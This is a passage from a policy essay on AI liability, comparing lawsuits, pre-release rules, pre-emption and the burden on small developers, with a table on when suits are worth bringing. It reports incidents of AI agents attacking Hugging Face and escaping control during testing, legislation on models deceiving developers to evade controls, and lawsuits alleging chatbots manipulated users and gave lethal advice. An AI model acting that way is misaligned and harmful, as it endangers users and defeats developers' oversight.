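The basic regime is best for the developer, even though the comprehensive one is best for society. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would give the developer a better incentive, because it might owe nothing if it took reasonable care. His figures only partly support this. If courts treated the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer would adopt it, since spending $50 million and owing nothing is better than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic regime. If courts demanded the comprehensive regime,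 compliance would cost $200 million, so the developer would do better to adopt the basic regime and risk bankruptcy.

So even a court that always identified the right precaution could not make this developer pay for it. A regulator could, by keeping the model off the market until the comprehensive regime was in place. But the regulator would need to know that the regime worked, and for AI this is often unknown.

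Weil would deal with this by making insurance compulsory. Van der Merwe and colleagues are open to the idea but note that insurers normally cap payouts and may be unable to cover a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate. If no insurer offered cover, Weil's requirement could be stricter than most licences.

### Gambling for survival

Liability can also make a company more reckless after it has caused a disaster. Suppose a lab worth $5 billion expects to owe $20 billion when a court rules. If it carries on cautiously, its owners will be left with nothing. If it rushes out a more powerful model with a one-in-ten chance of earning $30 billion, they have the same chance of keeping $15 billion. A second disaster would cost them nothing more, because they were going to lose everything anyway.

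Economists have long described this behaviour in companies close to bankruptcy, and Ramakrishnan calls it gambling for resurrection. Slow courts make it worse by giving the lab years to gamble. A negligence rule would weaken the temptation slightly, since the lab might still win the first case and would not want the jury to hear about new recklessness. The prospect of a government bailout would not remove the temptation, because executives could still expect to lose their money and status if the company failed.

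No AI company has yet faced a judgment large enough to test the prediction. If it is right, a rule that only made the lab publish a safety report would not stop the gamble, so someone would need the power to hold back the release.

### What Ramakrishnan would require

Ramakrishnan considers whether legislators could fix liability instead. They could add extra damages when a developer failed to look for a harm or disclose it, or had not hired independent investigators. They could also make executives personally liable for a catastrophe if the company had not hired such investigators or had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used. Personal liability would help most with insolvency, because executives could not escape it by letting the company fail. But executives can go bankrupt too, and all these penalties require someone to prove first that the developer caused harm.

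He thinks such changes are unlikely to be enough. In his view, the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and must give independent parties, either officials or private firms, the power to check that they do so before anyone is harmed.

Finding independent parties may be difficult. Ramakrishnan observes that former lab employees founded many of the leading testing organisations, that some probably still hold shares in the labs, and that the organisations depend on the labs' goodwill for access to their models. He raises this as an obstacle for plaintiffs looking for expert witnesses, but it applies equally to his own proposal. A legal right of access would end the dependence on goodwill but would not remove the shares or friendships.

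### From disclosure to licensing

Prior rules range from requiring a published document to requiring permission. The lightest are state disclosure laws like those of California, New York and, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois. None of these laws requires an official to approve a model.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan would go further with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks by the time it deployed the model. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks, and the bill provides for annual independent audits with published, redacted results. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), adds outside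 assessments of "very large" developers by licensed assessors, but does not require the developers to hold a licence.

The bill responds fairly directly to the concealment problem. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that three of the four events the bill counts as critical safety incidents need not have harmed anyone: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model. A lab would have to report these even if no victim could ever sue. The bill would also have Congress's audit office report each year on whether the AI auditors were still independent of the industry.

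Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would add government testing of AI models. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a developer would give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. A board at the federal standards institute would decide which capabilities make a model dangerous enough to be covered. A developer that refused could be fined at least $100,000 a day unless it withdrew the model and handed over access within seven days of a warning. But after testing, the agency could only offer advice. The law firm King & Spalding's note *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime, and adds that a developer could release the model even if the tests were unfinished.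 An executive order from June 2026 already invites companies to submit models for voluntary testing.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Hawley and Blumenthal, is stricter about what a developer must hand over. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Future of Life Institute's bill. The Energy Department would test these systems for loss of control, deception of their developers, use as weapons and threats to critical infrastructure, and could demand their code, training data and weights. A developer that released a system without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release its system even after a terrible report, although *Reason* described the bill as requiring the department's approval. Within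 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent scheme to Congress, including licensing requirements. Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) justifies the bill on the grounds that the risks were growing "unchecked and underreported".

The senators had proposed real licensing two years earlier. Their September 2023 framework would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with a new independent body. Licences would have depended on risk management, pre-deployment testing, data controls and incident reporting, and the body could have audited applicants. Another bipartisan group of senators proposed overseeing frontier models for a narrower purpose. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework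 to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, the aim was to stop foreign adversaries and other bad actors from using advanced AI to cause widespread harm.

In September 2026 Senate negotiators returned to the idea of letting the government block the release of an AI model. Their draft combined this power with a duty of care for AI companies and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Federal courts would also have a role, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). In effect, an official could ask before any accident whether a developer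 was taking reasonable care, which is the central question in a negligence case. Of these proposals, this draft comes closest to addressing Ramakrishnan's worry about a desperate lab.

### Protecting people who could never sue

The woman with the kidney injury could not find a lawyer for a $500,000 claim. If a rule had required the developer to test for dangerous drug combinations, she might never have needed one. The same test would protect a user who stood to lose only $2,000, and a rule on misuse could protect someone from a criminal using a model to steal their bank login. None of these people would have to know that the rule existed, identify the developer, prove anything or finance a case, though they might pay slightly more for the product, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out.

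This is the best argument for prior rules on grounds of access, and some civil society groups have adopted it. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media were among the groups that signed a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies. They also wanted states to keep the right to go further than Congress. Their minimum demands did not include a right for injured people to sue, although other groups, such as the Center for Humane Technology, put liability first.

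But a rule helps only if it covers the injury, and the federal proposals are mostly about catastrophes. Neither the Energy Department nor the National Security Agency would be looking for bad advice about painkillers. The woman could not enforce the rules herself, because Warner's bill leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, and Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill gives individuals no right to sue, although their 2023 framework called for one. The freelance writer whose guides went into the training data would gain little either, since the Energy Department could demand to see the data but the writer could not.

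### Do prior rules favour the largest companies?

Critics object that prior rules burden small companies most, and the burden includes more than the price of an audit. King & Spalding advise developers near Warner's threshold to document why a model is or is not covered, prepare secure transfers of its weights and coordinate technical, legal and government work before each release. Unlike a frontier lab, which can assign a team to this work, a volunteer project probably has nobody to do it.

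Large companies are also likely to have more influence over what the rules require. Officials need technical experts, many of whom work for the labs. Warner's board would include specialists affiliated with AI developers as well as unaffiliated ones. They would have to disclose their interests and stay out of decisions that directly benefited their employers, but the bill reserves no seat for consumer groups or small developers. According to King & Spalding, leading AI companies have proposed going further, with an industry body to oversee safety standards, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers.

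Supporters of prior rules reply that lawmakers can limit the duties to companies able to bear them. Training a student's model takes far fewer than 10^26 operations, and the FRONTIER Act adds duties as developers get larger. This answers much of the complaint about cost and fits Ramakrishnan's reasoning, since the dangers that worry him most come from a handful of companies.

The exemption is less secure for people who build on open-weight models. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use as a developer, and counts publishing a model as deploying it. A small team that substantially retrained a published frontier model could therefore have to give the Energy Department its code and data or face a fine of $1 million a day. Warner's definition depends on what a model can do, or could do after modification, so it would cover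 smaller developers as dangerous capabilities became cheaper to produce. Thresholds also don't prevent the largest labs from shaping the rules. If only those labs have to comply, they have the most reason to attend the meetings where officials decide what compliance means.

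## The case for limiting both in favour of smaller developers

Frontier labs can bear legal and compliance costs more easily than their small rivals, so some American writers expect both lawsuits and prior rules to protect the labs from competition. They would limit both, punish people who use AI to do harm, and leave developers mostly alone. Several work for free-market research groups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes the same case on behalf of what it calls "Little Tech", and it invests in such companies.

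### One product and fifty legislatures

Kevin Frazier, whom Weil was answering on state liability rules, is a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law. In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he accepts that some suits are "unquestionably warranted", such as Megan Garcia's against Character.AI and Google. She sued after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot and died by suicide. But Frazier doesn't want such cases to set the rules for the whole industry, because safety practices are still changing and judges without technical training could steer AI development in directions nobody intended.

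Frazier has no more confidence in state legislators. When he wrote, American lawmakers were considering more than 1,000 AI bills, most of them in the states. Attorneys general without AI specialists would often have to interpret terms such as "reasonable protections", and qualified auditors are scarce. Each new state law also adds legal work for a company that sells one product nationwide. If following each state's rules cost $20,000 a year, complying in all fifty states would cost $1 million, which is the entire revenue of a firm earning $1 million a year but 0.01% of the revenue of a lab earning $10 billion.

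Frazier's remedy is pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, he told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that Congress alone should govern the development of frontier models, while states should govern how people use them. He contrasts AI with pork. The Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in certain conditions, but that law did not change the pork itself or force farmers elsewhere to remake their whole operation. A lab can't afford a separate training run for each state, so one state's training rules would shape the model that everyone gets.

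This is a good argument for national rules on training, but it concerns the companies that train frontier models. A ten-person firm that builds on someone else's model has no such training run to protect. Most of the state rules it must follow cover how AI is used, and Frazier would leave those to the states.

### Where pre-emption stands

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law overriding state AI rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the broadest attempt, a ten-year moratorium, from a budget bill. Republicans later tried to add a block on state AI laws to the annual defence bill but dropped it, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. President Trump then issued an executive order, which cannot repeal state laws. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging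 ahead* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more, although the Justice Department has since gone to court against Colorado's law.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a narrower proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would spare laws on how people sell or use AI and laws of general application, including ordinary tort law. One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

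The two representatives then reworked part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Capitol Releases reported that they had narrowed the pre-emption clause and that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that opposed the June draft, now endorsed the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill would displace state safeguards. In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the draft that would let officials block a model. They had published no text by mid-September, according to Stan, and the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

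Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to outlast the election, though a federal standard could follow.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* expects the June draft to have most effect on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Those laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, so displacing them would relieve almost only the biggest labs. State laws on hiring software or on how companies offer chatbots, which a small firm might well have to follow, would probably survive. The draft would still help smaller developers, because its own duties would apply only to developers with revenue above $50 million.

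### How lawsuits could favour large companies

The argument about litigation covers more small firms, since anyone can be sued. *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, from the free-market think tank R Street, describes a supply chain in which a lab trains a model, a second firm adapts it and a third offers it to the public. None of them can tell in advance which one a court will blame, so they buy more insurance and avoid unusual products. If sued, they face years of discovery and arguments between experts. Many would settle weak claims to avoid the cost, so companies with large legal teams would last longest.

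R Street says that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on the tort system go to lawyers and administration. Dean Ball, a policy writer who shares many of R Street's views, gives a much lower estimate in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He puts the share that reaches victims at roughly half, which agrees with the figures Shavell collected. Even half is low compared with the federal vaccine-injury programme, which pays people without an ordinary lawsuit and, by Ball's account, delivers about 85% to them.

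Ball mainly objects to making developers pay when their customers misuse a model. People who lose money to telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks AI will be as basic to the economy as telephones are. He imagines a world of apes in which someone sells water that gives its drinkers human intelligence. If the seller had to pay for everything the drinkers did afterwards, nobody would sell it for long.

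The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks, because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for people who make them. Ball himself lists both among the safeguards that only the developer can take primary responsibility for.

Ball also expects liability to be particularly hard on open-weight developers. Because they can't monitor their users, a plaintiff could always argue that the weights should have stayed private. In his view, any liability rule would then work like strict liability for open models. This outcome isn't inevitable, since a court should weigh the benefits of publishing as well as the risks, but an open-weight developer would need enough money to defend the case until it could make that argument.

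Another of Ball's points weakens the case for favouring small firms. He writes that plaintiffs go after the defendant with the most money, and gives the example of Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its part in the harm, and the startup would be a less attractive one. The lawyer's inequality supports the same conclusion, because a lawyer working for a share of the damages gains nothing from suing a firm that can't pay. The danger to small firms comes mainly from nuisance claims, which patent holders do bring against startups. R Street gives no count of such claims over AI.

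### Punishing harmful use under existing law

Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute would rely on the laws that already apply to everyone. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025), he points out that a job applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether a biased manager, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm made the decision. By his account, Colorado's AI Act requires businesses that use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to take several steps against discrimination. A business that takes them all gets only a presumption that it used reasonable care, which a plaintiff can rebut. Lyons expects startups and nonprofits to avoid AI rather than bear these costs, while large companies absorb them.

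He prefers Utah's law, which makes companies disclose their use of generative AI to consumers and rules out "the AI did it" as a defence under consumer protection law. He also praises the Massachusetts attorney general for explaining how existing laws on consumers, discrimination and data security apply to AI. This approach costs small firms little and keeps whatever rights injured people already have, but it doesn't make those rights easier to use.

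Andreessen Horowitz's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* argues that audits and impact assessments are a weak substitute for prosecuting fraud and other crimes, and that they take time and money from startups, many of which don't employ a lawyer. It also warns that badly designed liability could create a "liability cartel" of companies rich enough to survive constant lawsuits. The firm acknowledges its interest and says that funds lasting 10 to 20 years need a market the public trusts. However, it uses "Little Tech" broadly, to mean startups and entrepreneurs of any size, and in 2023 it led an investment that valued Character.AI, the company Garcia sued, at $1 billion.

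a16z proposes several changes to the rules of litigation. Courts would presume that the user, rather than the developer, is liable for outputs the user prompted, unless the developer was clearly responsible. Developers could then win many cases on a motion to dismiss, before discovery begins. Lawmakers would consider capping damages and barring claims filed more than a fixed time after a product's release. They might also leave cases about AI development to government enforcers instead of private plaintiffs.

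The presumption would be awkward for the woman with the kidney injury, since she typed the question. a16z allows that medicine may need special rules. Without them, she would have to show at the start of the case that the developer was responsible, when most of the evidence would be in files she could see only through discovery. If only officials could sue, she would depend on an attorney general choosing her case.

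a16z also wants each defendant to pay only its own share of the damages, and says that this matters most to startups. Suppose a court awards the woman her $500,000 and puts 80% of the blame on the small chatbot firm and 20% on the lab that trained the model. The firm is bankrupt. If the defendants are jointly liable, the lab pays everything. Under a16z's rule it pays $100,000, and the woman loses $400,000. The startup gains nothing, because it had no money to lose. The rule would help a startup only where the startup was solvent and another defendant was not.

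### Certification in return for protection

Ball would protect certified developers from some lawsuits. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would publish safety and security standards. A developer could choose one, submit to an audit every year and receive a certificate. Nobody could then sue it in tort over harm that arises when other people misuse its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This safe harbour wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, or breaches of statutes such as civil rights law.

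The private bodies would compete on cost and method, which could tempt developers to pick the laxest. To counter this, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer that body certified loses its protection. A careful startup could therefore lose its protection because of another client's accident, although that risk also gives it a reason to choose a strict certifier.

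The effect on victims depends on the kind of harm. The woman who asked a health chatbot a health question could still sue, because that isn't misuse. Someone whose savings were stolen by a criminal using a certified model could sue the criminal, if the police found them, but could hold the developer liable only by proving something worse than ordinary carelessness.

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball considers other bargains, such as protecting developers from liability if they accept a central regulator or follow the industry's best practices. A startup with a better idea could ignore the best practices and rely on insurance. He is more interested in having AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial customer, in which the developer might accept more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. Companies that took part would be protected from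 tort claims. He accepts that contracts wouldn't suit catastrophes, and that liability alone does little to deter them.

California came closest to enacting such a bargain with SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. The March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm caused by a model or application that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Read literally, that would have covered the woman's claim too. Another version, summarised by BillTrack50, gave certified developers only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. McNerney's office said the standards would be voluntary and public, and that developers that failed to meet them could lose their certificates. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* adds that the attorney general could have approved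 industry consortia as certifying bodies for three-year terms, provided they were financially independent.

The bill stalled in committee in May 2025 and returned in 2026 in a different form. An analysis from the California Legislature describes a new state commission that would choose the "independent verification organizations". MLex reported that the Legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2026. GovBuddy's online tracker entry, *SB 813* (2026), lists 26 August as the date the bill became law, but that is before the reported final votes, so the entry may be wrong.

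### Who gains from a shield

Neither Ball's safe harbour nor a16z's presumption of user liability is limited to small developers, and Ball designed his for frontier companies. SB 813 offered protection to any developer that won a certificate. Legislators have used size limits in prior rules, such as the $50 million threshold in the Great American AI Act, but that threshold exempts developers from duties, not from lawsuits.

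The largest developers would therefore receive most of the benefit. In the earlier example of harm averaging one cent per user, a complete shield from damages would save the lab 50,000 times as much as the small developer. A $10 million cap on damages can favour the lab just as heavily. The most the lab could owe would be 0.1% of its $10 billion annual revenue, while a firm earning $1 million a year could still owe ten years' revenue.

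Certification, like any other audit, would be easy for the lab to afford and hard for the small firm. Victims who could not sue the lab would then have more reason to sue the uncertified firm that built a product on the lab's model. Ball hopes that competition will lower the price and that some certifiers will specialise in startups or open-weight models. The liability shield could help small developers if that happened, but a legislature would have to grant it before knowing the outcome.

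The case for cheaper ways to end groundless suits seems much stronger for small firms, which can least afford a defence. A legislature could restrict early dismissal to developers below a certain revenue. But a small developer can injure someone as badly as a large one, and its victims are already the least likely to collect damages.

A reader commenting on Ball's essay on Hyperdimensional objected more generally that litigation costs also keep injured people from enforcing their rights. The reader argued that legal bills will probably hurt the injured person more than they hurt the developer, so the answer is to make lawsuits cheaper instead of excusing careless developers. The reader also noted that a contract between a developer and its customer does nothing for a stranger whom the product injures. Weil, writing in Noema, also rejects the idea that AI companies already face too much liability,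 given how much a victim has to prove.

Lower costs on both sides would help small developers and injured users. R Street lists among its alternatives quick redress for common disputes without the cost of litigation, but it doesn't explain who would run such a scheme or how a claimant would get the developer's test results.

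## Who can afford to sue an AI company after an injury

Suppose a suit against an AI company costs $300,000 and has a 30% chance of success. A lawyer working for a one-third contingency fee will take it only if the damages exceed $3 million, ten times the cost.

Those inputs are assumptions, but they are plausible for a plaintiff who needs experts in both medicine and machine learning and faces a well-funded defendant. The table applies them to four injuries, using illustrative damages.

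| Injury | Damages | Lawyer's expected fee | Expected result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a teenager | $8 million | $800,000 | $500,000 gain |
| Permanent disability | $5 million | $500,000 | $200,000 gain |
| Kidney damage after wrong drug advice | $500,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 loss |
| Penalty after wrong tax advice | $4,000 | $400 | $299,600 loss |

A lawyer would take the first two cases and decline the others. Whether bad medical advice leads to a suit can therefore depend on how much harm it does. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a claim that ChatGPT's advice led a pastor to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that another family alleges ChatGPT told their teenage son a combination of drugs was safe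 and that the combination killed him. The woman with the kidney injury got a similar wrong answer, but she survived.

Grouping cases lowers the minimum claim. If 20 plaintiffs share $200,000 of common work, such as searching the company's files, and each case needs another $100,000, the cost per case falls to $110,000. Each claim must then exceed $1.1 million, which is still more than twice the woman's loss. Evidence of outrageous conduct also helps. Ramakrishnan notes that juries tend to award more in punitive damages, and in practice for pain and suffering, the worse they think the defendant behaved.

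### What the families' suits have achieved

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her lawyers came from Tech Justice Law (2026), a nonprofit that brings cases over harm from technology, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a commercial firm. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. Conway allowed product liability claims about the app's design and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

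That ruling took away the defendants' cheapest way to end the case, but it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Settling spared the families years of litigation, but it also removed the chance of an appeals ruling and of the public learning more from a trial.

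Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. The suits probably contributed, but Congress and regulators were also pressuring the company, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the suits.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, represented by Tech Justice Law and the commercial firm Edelson. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week and that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Ramakrishnan notes that several later complaints repeat these allegations. In one of them, First County Bank also alleges that Microsoft approved the model through a joint safety board while knowing that the testing had been cut short. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. It introduced parental controls about a month after his parents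 sued.

California's courts have grouped many of the suits against OpenAI into a single San Francisco proceeding, number 5431, called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Grouping lets plaintiffs share costs, which lowers the smallest claim worth bringing. More than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI in June 2026 (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026), and by October there were dozens of private suits (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

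Three suits that Tech Justice Law announced on 16 October, all alleging death or severe illness, show the kind of injury that leads to a lawsuit. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. In the others, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that the chatbot manipulated them for months and that they developed psychosis. The Social Media Victims Law Center is co-counsel in the first case, and McKool Smith, a large trial firm, in the other two. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a similar complaint.

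The firms have not published their fee terms. The commercial ones probably work for a contingency fee, so even with a nonprofit involved, they still have to consider whether a case is likely to pay enough. The nonprofit can contribute legal research, publicity and some lawyers' time, which makes marginal cases more attractive to a commercial partner.

The companies' defences are still developing. Stan reports that courts have rejected attempts to protect chatbots with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. But Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* describes OpenAI's request that a federal court in Florida dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product. If a judge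 accepts the second argument, product liability claims will fail even with strong evidence of a bad design. This uncertainty lowers every plaintiff's chance of winning and so raises the minimum claim worth bringing.

### Suits by state attorneys general

A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue even when one victim's damages would not cover the costs. Taxpayers pay the staff, and consumer protection statutes set penalties for each violation, whether or not anyone can prove a large loss.

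Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Sam Altman personally and five OpenAI companies. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and deceptive trade practices, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

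Florida is also using outside lawyers in its suit against OpenAI. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* lists three lawyers from Keller Postman, a private firm that represents plaintiffs, alongside the attorney general's team. Keller Postman's *Florida Files First in the Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announces the appointment but doesn't disclose the fee. If the fee is a share of the recovery, a version of the contingency incentive would apply here too, because the firm would gain more from a large payment than from a change in how ChatGPT treats children.

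After a dispute over which court would hear the case, a federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes a request to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. Such an order would work much like a licence, except that a county judge would decide the conditions. Lawsuits can therefore lead to prior rules, though only for the company being sued.

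On 14 October eight more states sued in their own courts. Seven have Republican attorneys general (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia), and the eighth is Arizona. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share the same counsel and contain large identical passages. Sharing this work spreads the cost of drafting and research across the eight states.

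The states mainly claim that OpenAI told parents and other users its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. Their examples of harm include suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, so the states can use as evidence two injuries that no contingency lawyer would accept on their own. Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states want fines of up to $50,000 per violation, deletion of user data and limits on testing advanced models, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026).

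California's suit of 16 November is about a different danger, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists eight state-employed lawyers under Attorney General Rob Bonta and states that California pays no filing fee. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares.

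California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents as one violation, the penalty would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled users, the penalty would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and return money it obtained improperly.

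The case also shows that a state can get information from an AI company more easily than a private plaintiff can, though still with difficulty. Attorneys general can issue subpoenas before they sue, whereas a private plaintiff must usually survive a motion to dismiss before discovery. According to Xinhua, California's investigators learned that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while the company had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. But the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and a family's lawyer can expect at least as much resistance.

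States can share the work of investigating an AI company. On 12 June, New York served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). In such investigations, one state takes the lead and the others share the evidence (The Innovation Attorney, *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*). OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

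The courts have decided little in these cases beyond which court should hear Florida's. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls, in August, after Florida sued and before the eight states did. It also says it has strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face attack. Those changes came before California's suit, so the attack and the investigations are more likely to have prompted them than the suit. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that California was singling the company out over a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

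### Arbitration, concrete injury and financial loss

Some people who could find a lawyer still can't get into court. OpenAI's terms for American consumers bar class actions and require most disputes to go to arbitration, a private hearing with no jury and little right of appeal. Users can opt out within 30 days of accepting the terms, but few people read them, and fewer opt out.

Arbitration can affect whether a lawyer takes a case. It can be quicker and cheaper than a trial, but the evidence usually stays private, so one victim's case does little to help the next. Losing the right to a class action matters most for small claims, because a lawyer can no longer combine a thousand losses of $2,000. A contract can also limit the damages. A Texas mother using the name Jane Doe testified to the Senate in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration over her son's injuries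 and to cap its liability at $100.

Arbitration clauses bind only some claimants. A stranger who loses money to an AI agent's fraud never agreed to them, and a minor can often cancel a contract. Attorneys general aren't bound by their residents' agreements either. Not every company connected to a chatbot can rely on the chatbot's terms. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to force into arbitration a group of ChatGPT users who sued over its cloud-computing deal with OpenAI, but that the judge dismissed their antitrust claim.

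To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must also have suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses had standing to sue for damages over those reports. The rest also alleged that the company had broken a federal statute, but they lacked standing because no one had seen the errors in their files.

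The woman with the kidney injury would easily meet this test, but a man who received the same advice and noticed the mistake before taking the tablets would not, however careless the developer had been. Claims about misused data may also fail the test when nobody can point to a consequence, which is a problem for suits under privacy statutes that provide a fixed sum per violation.

State courts set their own rules on who can sue, which is one reason to file there, but those rules are often similar to the federal courts'. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private person can sue only if they have lost money or property. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is using the same law, doesn't have to show that anyone did.

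Negligence law mainly protects people from injury to their bodies and property, and Ramakrishnan explains that there is no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. If a developer carelessly releases an agent that defrauds someone, the victim may have no negligence claim against the developer. Strict liability of the kind Weil helped draft in Rhode Island would address this case, but most states have no such law.

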